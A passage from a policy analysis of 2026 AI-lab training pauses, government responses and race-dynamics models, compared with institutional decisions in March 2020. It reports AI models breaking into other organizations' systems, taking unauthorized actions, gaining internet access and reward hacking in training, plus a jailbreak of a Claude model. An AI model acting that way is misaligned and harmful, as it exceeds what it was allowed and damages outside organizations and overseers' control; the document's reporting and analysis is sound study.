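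| OpenAI stops internal use of a model, before July | Unauthorized actions by that model | Not given | No serious harm reported |
| OpenAI halts RL, July to August | Hugging Face attack, and Astra's test results | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic halts evaluations and some RL, August | Break-ins by Claude models | Up to several weeks | Yes |
| Meta delays Muse, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Not known | Yes, but the link is unconfirmed |
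| OpenAI halts training and internal use, September | A research model's internet access | 11 days | Yes, in earlier incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorized behavior by the model | No end date reported | Not by this model |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | No specific incident | At least six weeks | Yes, but not given as the reason |

Only Anthropic's delay in November was clearly a response to the dangers of AI in general. OpenAI's halt in July and August and Anthropic's in August came after the companies' own models had harmed other organizations. OpenAI's September pause was similar to these two, because although the immediate incident was contained, the company was already dealing with a series of others. Meta's delay is too poorly documented to classify.

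In the remaining four cases, the companies paused after seeing warning signs in their own models or training systems, before those particular problems had done serious harm outside the companies. These cases show that developers sometimes act on evidence short of an accident, but they were among the less disruptive pauses. Anthropic lost three days of training in one case and restricted changes to its tasks in another, and OpenAI withheld one unreleased model from its staff and another from its customers.

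No developer is known to have paused because of another company's accident alone. Anthropic began searching its records because of OpenAI's disclosure, but paused only after finding break-ins by its own models. Google's models had done similar damage in May, and the attack on Hugging Face is not known to have led Google to pause either. OpenAI called that attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, but for four months the known pauses followed problems at the company that paused.

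Almost all the stated reasons come from the companies, which had an interest in looking careful. When Anthropic withheld a model from public release in the spring, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization, objected that this served the company's "safety first" image and prevented independent experts from checking its claims. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* also quotes another observer, who thought the claims were substantial and the decision was not theater. Khlaaf's objection applies less to the training pauses after the summer's attacks, because Hugging Face had detected its break-in independently and METR and Redwood had investigated it. It applies more strongly to GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders cannot use and whose behavior only OpenAI has described.

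## Governments, AI warnings and what companies said they could not do alone

When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, American states and the European Union already had laws covering AI developers, but few of these laws could make a company stop. For most of the year, governments asked for information, tested models and obtained promises from companies. The only known order that led a company to withdraw a leading model came in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company objected to the order.

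### The American order of June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

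The directive was an export control, a rule on what companies may supply to foreigners. The US government had long used such controls on the chips that train AI. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of such a control on a particular frontier model, one of the most capable models available.

The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards, in this case those against misuse for hacking. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours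 attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a method that worked broadly.

Anthropic's account is the only detailed one, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The government's motives are open to question too. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply chain blacklist, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials were responding to a serious AI warning. But the episode shows that the US government could make a company withdraw a model within hours, without a new law from Congress.

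### Europe's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, against providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The law had set that date in advance, and it fell close to the Hugging Face attack by coincidence. Providers of the most capable models must monitor them once they are on the market, report serious incidents, and have outside experts test the models. A company with inadequate safeguards can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

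The Commission's AI Office first used its powers that month by sending requests for information. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and calls such requests formal and legally binding. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI systems under the same law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. It is therefore uncertain whether the developers of general-purpose models had to reply in August, though the companies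 asked about safety did.

On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions specifically about the year's incidents, asking how many there had been and which had taken place in Europe. OpenAI had identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack about fifteen weeks earlier. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that she thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

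Most of those incidents happened while companies were testing or training models, and some legal experts argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* responded that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, a developer that finds dangerous behavior in a contained model, as Anthropic did in February, would have no duty under these rules to stop training it.

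### American laws and inquiries

The United States had no federal law on frontier AI when companies began to pause, and still had none in early December. President Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, but President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office.

States went further. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. It is mainly about disclosure and gives officials no general power to halt a model's training. Illinois added an audit law in July. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it could not have influenced any of the pauses in 2026.

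The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI's July disclosure, according to a person quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The Hugging Face attack therefore did not prompt the inquiry, which later expanded to include rogue AI systems. The agency confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally enforceable civil investigative demands for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

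These demands require the companies to hand over documents, but not to change how they train models. Consumer protection law is also a poor fit for the problem, because the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company can be entirely honest with its customers while training a model it cannot control.

In mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

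The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their congressional vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm still considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain because Trump remains president. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said his party had set up a working group on AI three years earlier. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

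The bill closest to the companies' own warnings may be the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting in November. Her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. It would override only weaker state laws, and her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Members of both parties also formed a House caucus that plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions, but it can only advise Congress, not issue orders.

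### Tests, promises and talks

The UK AI Security Institute can warn the public about a model but cannot forbid its release. Its August report on Mythos 5 gave the public at least one finding that did not depend on what a developer chose to disclose. But the model misbehaved during the institute's own test, so official testing carries some of the risk it is meant to measure.

The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. OpenAI was then nine days into its second halt in training. Trump called the approach "self-policing", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

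The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when administration officials met the companies again. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each "will aim" to have a committee of its board review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened at Hugging Face. If the companies keep to these dates, the first auditors will start more than five months after that attack.

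Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, calls the accord's approach to auditing a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would gain from stricter rules on who may audit, but her question is fair, because an auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. When Trump met Xi Jinping in China in November, the two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Neither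 side therefore has a text to hold the other to. The agreement also concerns the use of AI in war and would not slow the training of new models in either country.

### What companies said they could not do alone

Before any of the year's incidents became public, Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

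Anthropic still paused several times that year, including the delay to its next model in November, but these pauses were at its own discretion. Under the earlier policy, an outsider could ask whether the company had kept a written promise.

The reasoning behind the change is common among AI developers. If one company stops for a year while its rivals carry on, it loses customers and some of its researchers to them. The rivals then build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a few months later than the careful company would have. The public is hardly safer, and the most cautious developer has lost its influence over how others build and use the technology. A rule that stopped every company at once would avoid this. Companies cannot easily make such a rule themselves, so they ask governments for one.

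The pauses of 2026 do not really test this argument, because most of those with a known length lasted a few weeks or less, and a company can probably make up that much time. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in further development is better evidence. Pressure from investors and competitors may explain why the wait is less than a quarter as long as Anthropic's chief executive thought sensible, but it did not stop the company from adopting one.

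Calls for government action grew more frequent over the summer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions are too slow and compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, eleven days before its second halt.

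Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. By then he was asking the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, quotes his warning that AI, if badly managed, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, the only one of these steps a single company could take. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

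Zuckerberg dissented a few days after Amodei's essay, citing Meta's delay of Muse and implying that no general slowdown was needed. His example supports the view that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals, but it is less helpful for deciding what should happen if those rivals do not hold back. Views within Meta may also differ. On 22 November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI and urging researchers to leave the "default path".

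Trump rejected any slowing of AI. In September he wrote that he would "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein things in if necessary. In China in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". His administration's main reason for leaving developers alone is the need to win a race with China. Companies make much the same argument about their rivals, saying they cannot stop unless the others do. The government could stop all the American companies, but it says that doing so would risk losing the race to China.

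Most Americans seem to want more caution. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Respondents did not have to choose between that control and a lead over China, so the poll doesn't show how they would weigh the two.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

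Some critics think that warnings and calls for regulation are partly advertising. Quartz called an essay that Amodei published in January a "positioning statement" as well as an assessment of threats. After Anthropic objected to the June directive, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that some things mattered more than "pre-IPO valuation", a reference to Anthropic's coming sale of shares. Virkkunen also said that talk of human extinction might be part of the companies' marketing, but added that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market.

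Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepts the warnings and thinks they make the companies' conduct harder to excuse. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he compares trying to build superintelligence, AI more capable than any human, to "playing Russian roulette".

A call for regulation can also be a way to delay. A company that asks for a law Congress is unlikely to pass for a year or more gives up nothing in the meantime, and can answer every demand to stop by saying the government should act first. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in December that Nvidia's conduct over chip sales to China showed why technology executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves. The senators who want binding rules for AI developers make a similar case. The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development first, to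 give Congress time to write good laws.

Anthropic's behavior in June gives the critics some support. On Wednesday 10 June it called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, and on Friday it protested when the government blocked two of Anthropic's own models. The company answered that it had asked for a process set out in law, "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and had received an unexplained letter. This distinction is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had also said what evidence would justify withdrawing a model it considered safe.

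Self-interest does not fully explain the companies' requests for regulation, since OpenAI and Anthropic lost time and money in their pauses and an audit law would cost them more. But a general request for rules commits the companies to little, so their response to particular bills will be better evidence of their motives. AP reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight they would accept.

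### The first response to each warning

In March 2020, governments issued orders matching most of the well-known private decisions within about three weeks. As of early December 2026, nearly five months after the Hugging Face attack, no government is known to have ordered a developer to stop training a model. The table therefore also includes weaker government responses, such as questions, public reports and voluntary agreements. Some of these were not reactions to the warning listed beside them.

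| Warning (2026) | First company action | First known government action |
|---|---|---|
| February to April: reward hacking and flawed training tasks at Anthropic | Anthropic discards three days of training in February and freezes changes to tasks in April | None |
| May: Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | No pause known; Google confirms the break-ins on 18 September | None specific to this case |
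| June: reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | None before the order; Anthropic disputes the danger | Binding US directive, 12 June |
| July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI restricts its most capable models after identifying them on 20 July | EU requests about safety in general, late August; questions about the incidents, 6 November |
| 30 July: Anthropic reports break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic pauses some tests and training in August, exact day not given | UK AI Security Institute reports a separate Claude incident, 4 August |
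| 7 August: OpenAI finds that Astra may reach its highest cybersecurity risk level | OpenAI delays parts of the model's development and adds monitoring | No order known |
| 20 September: an OpenAI research model gains internet access | OpenAI halts training the same day | Voluntary White House accord on AI safety in general, 29 September |

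## Why some organizations moved first, and whether AI developers have the same reasons

Most of the organizations that stopped early in March 2020 either lost little by stopping or could hardly have continued. Microsoft's office staff could work from home, and a company that pulled out of Mobile World Congress lost only its place at a trade fair. The NBA had billions of dollars at stake, but it could not have kept to its schedule with one team in quarantine and others exposed. SXSW and Tesla, which held out, had a lot to lose by stopping and could still operate.

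AI developers fit neither description well. A pause costs them something, and an accident rarely prevents them from carrying on the next day.

### Six conditions

Six conditions account for much of the difference between the cases. The entries below are rough judgments. "Visible" means the organization had an infection, an accident or a failed test of its own.

| Organization and decision | Danger visible inside? | Cost of stopping | Would rivals gain? | One person able to decide? | Others stopping too? | Harm to outsiders |
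|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibitors leave Mobile World Congress, February 2020 | No | Low | Little | Not known | Yes, more each day | Some |
| Microsoft sends Seattle staff home, 4 March | Not the stated reason | Low | No | A few senior leaders | Yes | Large |
| SXSW waits for the city, 6 March | No | Very high, uninsured | Little | A few organizers | Participants were leaving | Large |
| Claremont McKenna sends students home, 11 March | No | Moderate | No | Yes, after consulting | Yes, many | Large |
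| NBA suspends season, 11 March | Yes | High, but hard to continue | Little | Yes | Only the Ivy League | Large |
| Apple closes shops, 14 March | Partly, from China | Moderate | A little | Apparently | Some | Large |
| Tesla keeps its factory open, 17–23 March | Not known | High | Possibly | Yes | Yes, under orders | Large |
| Smithfield keeps its plant open until April | Yes | High | Probably | Not known | Few | Large |
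| Google is not known to pause after break-ins, May 2026 | Yes | Rises with length | Probably | Not known | No | Possibly very large |
| OpenAI halts RL, July–August 2026 | Yes | Rises with length | Probably | Not known | No | Possibly very large |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November 2026 | No new incident | Some, no figure given | Probably | Apparently | Not at the time | Possibly very large |

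Visible danger often determined when an organization stopped, but it did not guarantee that it would. Smithfield's pork plant and the cruise lines carried on after their first outbreaks. The infected player mattered so much to the NBA largely because quarantine would have wrecked its schedule anyway. An AI model that breaks into another company's computers does not disrupt its developer's operations in that way. OpenAI could physically have kept training after the Hugging Face attack, so stopping was much more of a choice for OpenAI than for the NBA.

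How much a pause costs a company depends on what stops. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted training but kept selling their existing models, so their pauses were more like sending office staff home than like closing Apple's shops. The cost comes later, when the next model is late, and grows with each week of the pause. That may be one reason most of the pauses were short.

Most of the private decisions of 2020 gave rivals little advantage. The major American leagues all stopped within a day or so of one another, and a student whose college moved online could not transfer to one that hadn't. An AI developer's customers can switch much more easily. Anthropic wrote this concern into its policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause in cases where it lacks a significant lead.

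An organization acts faster when one person has the authority to decide, whether the decision is to shut down or to carry on. Adam Silver used his authority to suspend the NBA's season within two hours. Elon Musk used his to keep making cars, and Jerry Falwell Jr. used his to invite students back to Liberty University. The chief executives of AI companies seem to have similar power, at least over short pauses, as Dario Amodei's delay of Anthropic's next model suggests.

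Outsiders stood to suffer in nearly every case in the table, so this condition does little to explain which organizations moved first. It is more relevant to whether they moved soon enough.

### When stopping is worth it

An organization that considers only its own interests will stop when

p × L > C,

where p is the chance that carrying on causes harm that stopping would have prevented, L is what the organization itself would lose from that harm, and C is what it costs to stop. Society should also count the losses of everyone else, E, so its rule is

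p × (L + E) > C.

Strictly, society's C should also include what stopping costs other people, such as the temporary workers in Barcelona who lost their trade fair jobs. The example below leaves out those costs.

Suppose an AI developer finds a flaw in its training and considers a six-week pause. All the numbers here are invented. Carrying on has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, which would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. The pause would cost $200 million. For the developer, the pause prevents an expected loss of

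0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million,

which is less than $200 million, so it carries on. For society, the pause prevents an expected loss of

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion,

which is five times the cost, so the developer ought to stop.

Now add a rival that would win $300 million of the developer's business during the pause. The developer's cost rises to $500 million. Society's cost is still about $200 million, because the other $300 million only moves from one company to another. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest chance of an accident that would justify a pause:

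| Who decides | Cost of the pause | Loss from an accident | Smallest chance that justifies a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 million | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| Developer without a rival | $200 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| Developer with a rival | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% |

If the two companies agreed to pause together, neither would gain business from the other, and the developer's threshold for pausing would return from 10% to 4%, still ten times society's 0.4%. Coordination among AI developers, which Amodei asked for in September 2026, would therefore solve only part of the problem in this example. If the danger were between 0.4% and 4%, both companies would still carry on when society would want them to stop. A binding law could close this gap, as could making developers pay for the damage they cause to others.

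The rival may also recreate the risk as well as win the customers. If it trains a similar model with the same flaw, one company's pause might reduce the overall chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit to society would then be 0.002 × $50 billion, or $100 million, and the pause would not be worth its cost even for society. This is the best case for the developers' argument that stopping alone achieves nothing, but it requires the rival to replace nearly all of the risk. If the pause still removed one percentage point, it would be worth $500 million, and the developer ought to stop whatever its rival did. This problem hardly arose in March 2020, because the students Stanford sent home did not start attending lectures at other universities.

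Real organizations do not know p. Silver did not know it even with a confirmed case and daily infection counts. AI developers have no agreed way to estimate the probability of something much worse from a break-in or a failed test, so two companies can make opposite decisions about the same incident without either being reckless by its own estimate.

### When a rival is a reason to race

Developers who disagree about the danger may also disagree about what kind of competition they are in. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, illustrates this with two-player games. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons uses up one unit of a player's resources, and a player with more weapons than the other takes the other's ten units. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. In what Grace calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything both players own, so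 a player who understands the game has no reason to build, even if the other player might.

The game that seems closest to AI lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything and a 50% chance that they end up in the ordinary arms race. A player who builds alone has an equal chance of ending up at −11 or +9, for an average of −1. The averages for one player are:

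| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | −6 |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to build, but if both expect a race, they will race. The best choice also depends on the chance of disaster in the game. A player should always build if it is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the other player if it is in between. These percentages have no meaning outside the game, and Grace points out that human extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten times what the research costs.

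The game helps make sense of the public disagreement in September 2026. Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, which is consistent with thinking the players were in the middle range. Mark Zuckerberg implied that no general slowdown was needed, which is consistent with thinking disaster unlikely. Their companies' interests could also explain both positions, so the statements are only weak evidence of what either man believes.

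Grace also built a more detailed spreadsheet model, in which each developer divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, a developer faces a rival that puts everything into speed. If the developer puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero, and half of its safety work also benefits the rival. The developer still does best by putting everything into safety, because making the rival safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. The result depends on the numbers Grace chose, and she calls the models flawed.

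The 2026 incidents offer some support for the idea that safety work helps competitors, since Anthropic found its own break-ins by following up on OpenAI's disclosure.

Restraint is also less unusual than talk of races suggests. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution or for ethical reasons, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. But governments were responsible for much of this. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration kept strep A vaccines out of human trials for about three decades. Her examples are better evidence that societies can restrain a profitable technology than that competing companies will restrain themselves.

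### How one decision leads to another

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) studied decisions with two options, such as whether to join a riot, where each person's benefits and drawbacks depend on what others do. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. In terms of the rule above, each organization that stops lowers C for the rest, and an organization's threshold is the number of others that must stop before C falls below p × L.

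In a group of ten organizations with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the one with threshold 0 stops on its own. That is enough for the one with threshold 1 to stop. Two have now stopped, which is enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have stopped.

If a single organization's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the organization with threshold 0 still stops, but nobody is willing to be second, so the other nine carry on. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Granovetter's own example, with 100 people, works the same way. He argued that counting the preferences of a group's members is not enough to predict the group's behavior, because a very small change in those preferences can produce a very different outcome.

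This is a reason to be cautious about judging organizations' willingness by how many of them act, both in 2020 and in 2026. Every large American university moved online within about two weeks, but most of their presidents might have waited much longer if a few early ones had waited. If few AI developers stop, most of the others may still be willing to, but only after a second developer has joined the first.

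A developer that has an accident of its own may stop regardless of what the others do, as if its threshold were zero. In the group of ten where only one stopped, if such an accident made a second developer stop, the other eight would follow. But none of the pauses of 2026 is known to have led another developer to stop. Either the other developers' thresholds were high or they did not take notice of the pauses.

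Secrecy may explain part of this. An organization can follow a decision only if it knows about it. Other leagues knew of the NBA's suspension within minutes, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several of their pauses only after they had ended, when rivals could no longer join them.

The model also treats every decision as all or nothing and every organization as equally influential, and neither assumption fits either year well. The NBA's suspension clearly influenced other leagues more than the Ivy League's cancellation had. AI developers can pause for three days or hold back one of several models. The clearest case of one developer imitating another required little sacrifice, when Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators.

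### Did institutions waste the warnings?

AI safety researchers began to argue about the lessons of March 2020 within a few months. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the pessimistic case in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People who find a slow takeoff reassuring expect it to leave time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a serious problem.

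Krakovna argued that COVID-19 offered all of these advantages and that most institutions failed to use them. Countries had learned from SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not adapt those lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month of warning to stock up on protective equipment and build testing capacity, but most did neither. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". She concluded that a gradual takeoff might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved, though she called the argument fairly speculative.

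Her point about consensus fits the private cases well. Anyone who acted before most people agreed on the danger risked looking foolish, while people who dismissed the danger looked prudent. The president of Claremont McKenna and the head of F5 Networks both felt this risk. The NBA's commissioner had an expert adviser from January, but the league kept playing in full arenas until 11 March. So private organizations also wasted weeks of warning, even though many acted before their governments.

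The AI developers' record in 2026 partly supports Krakovna's argument. OpenAI missed early signs of trouble, and Google kept its own incident private for months. But Anthropic acted on flaws in its training in February and April, before any known harm to outsiders, and her argument gave no reason to expect that.

Krakovna later reviewed her post and stood by it. She added that she thought governments had generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, so institutions might improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. OpenAI's behavior fits this, since it halted training on the day of its September incident. But that incident closely resembled the one in the summer, so the halt does not show how OpenAI would respond to an unfamiliar kind of danger.

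### Two months, or years

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI safety research, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been. He thought AI would be different because people would have longer to decide and could prevent dangerous AI systems from being built, whereas nobody can prevent every new virus. He also expected AI to bring fewer new problems, since the causes of misbehavior should stay much the same as systems become more powerful.

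In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Shah argued that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He thought this was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a gradual AI takeoff, in which he expected the relevant decisions to take several years. But he cautioned that AI might never produce a crisis mode in which institutions decide quickly.

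So far the qualification has held up better than the reassurance. No government is yet known to have ordered a halt to training. One reason may be that nobody is known to have died in the 2026 incidents, while by mid-March 2020 deaths were rising daily. The developers went into something like crisis mode within hours or days of discovering an accident, but this did not spread to governments or, as far as anyone knows, to Google. Shah may still be right, because he was writing about years and only a few months have passed.

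His point about prevention also has some support. A developer can throw away a faulty version of a model, as Anthropic did in February, and no health department could do that with the virus. But prevention depends on a few companies. In 2020, most of the fall in visits to shops came from customers' own decisions, and anyone could reduce their risk by staying home. An ordinary person has no similar way to avoid the effects of a dangerous AI model, so public fear could reduce the risk only through pressure from customers, employees or voters.

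A commenter, Raemon, challenged Shah's claim about new problems, arguing that many of the failures of 2020 involved problems people already understood, such as slow approval of tests and a three-week delay before lockdowns when simple arithmetic already favored acting. Shah conceded that this weakened his point.

Raemon predicted that, if things went reasonably well, technology companies full of specialists would make most of the decisions about AI. He expected them to fail in the ways technology companies usually do, through internal politics. Several companies would have similar technology, and some would be cautious while others lacked the political strength to slow down. He thought the military might also try to take over.

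Much of this looks accurate in hindsight. Several companies had similar models in 2026, and those models broke into other organizations' systems within months of one another. The companies made nearly all the decisions about when to stop. But OpenAI's main known failure looks more like poor communication than politics, because the managers who restarted its tests did not understand what another team had already seen. Outsiders reading a company's own report would find it hard to tell which of the two kinds of failure had occurred.

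Raemon also expected some regulator to "wield the one hammer we know how to wield". Shah doubted this because it did not match his impression of the people who work on AI policy. The first American responses suggest that Raemon was partly right, since they relied on export controls and consumer protection law, which were designed for other problems.

Other readers questioned the comparison. One thought the pandemic was more like a sudden takeoff, because the virus appeared from nowhere, while the effects of increasingly capable AI would be as obvious as cars in the street. Krakovna replied that the months of crisis in 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, and that a gradual takeoff was more like the years of neglect beforehand. She also doubted that seeing AI everywhere would settle the argument, since people with a harmless robot at home might take it as proof that there was nothing to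 fear. By September 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, a level of concern she hadn't expected until a late stage. The president of the United States disagreed, which mattered more than public opinion for whether anyone issued an order.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, written later in the pandemic, predicted a middling response to AI because the middle outcome is what usually happens. It also warned that the subject would become political and attract misinformation. A reader objected that the middle outcome is no comfort if humanity also dies in that one. The prediction is a reasonable default for ordinary crises, but it doesn't establish how good a response has to be to prevent a disaster.

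### Soares on governments and laboratories

In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, drew a pessimistic lesson from the pandemic. He had told colleagues to treat policy on biological risks after COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. Their test case was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few people had a financial interest in it, governments often paid for it, and the world had just been through a pandemic that killed millions. As far as he could see, campaigners had still achieved almost nothing. He argued that if they could not get this research restricted under those conditions, they would not get governments to restrain AI, where opponents of restriction have enormous sums at stake.

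Some people who replied thought he expected results too soon. One said that political campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a major reform, citing an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped pass an American law on drug prices. Later events partly support that reply. In May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Although that is fast for a campaign, it is a very long time for a developer that trains several new models a year.

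Another commenter pointed to threats that governments had taken seriously, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the computer failures expected in 2000. Action is more likely when the harm is sudden, the story is simple and the decision makers are personally threatened. The AI incidents of 2026 had few of these features. They involved break-ins that were hard to picture, and most of the victims were other technology companies.

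One reader accepted Soares's doubts about policy but imagined a warning prompting the leading AI laboratories to slow down voluntarily, perhaps giving safety researchers a couple of extra years. A colleague who defended Soares said he was more hopeful about corporations than about governments. The reader's prediction comes closest in this debate to what happened in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused without any new law or order, although their pauses gained weeks rather than years.

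Soares doubted that governments would respond sensibly to a warning, and events so far have largely supported that doubt too, apart from the American order of June 2026. The order shows that governments can respond forcefully, but not that they will do so sensibly.

### Scientists and companies that restrained themselves before

Earlier examples of voluntary restraint over a dangerous technology are rare. A summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, looked for cases in which private scientists or companies had coordinated, with little government involvement, to reduce a risk to others. The fellow chose six of 20 possible cases for closer study, including efforts by biology journals to limit the publication of dangerous research and by makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers.

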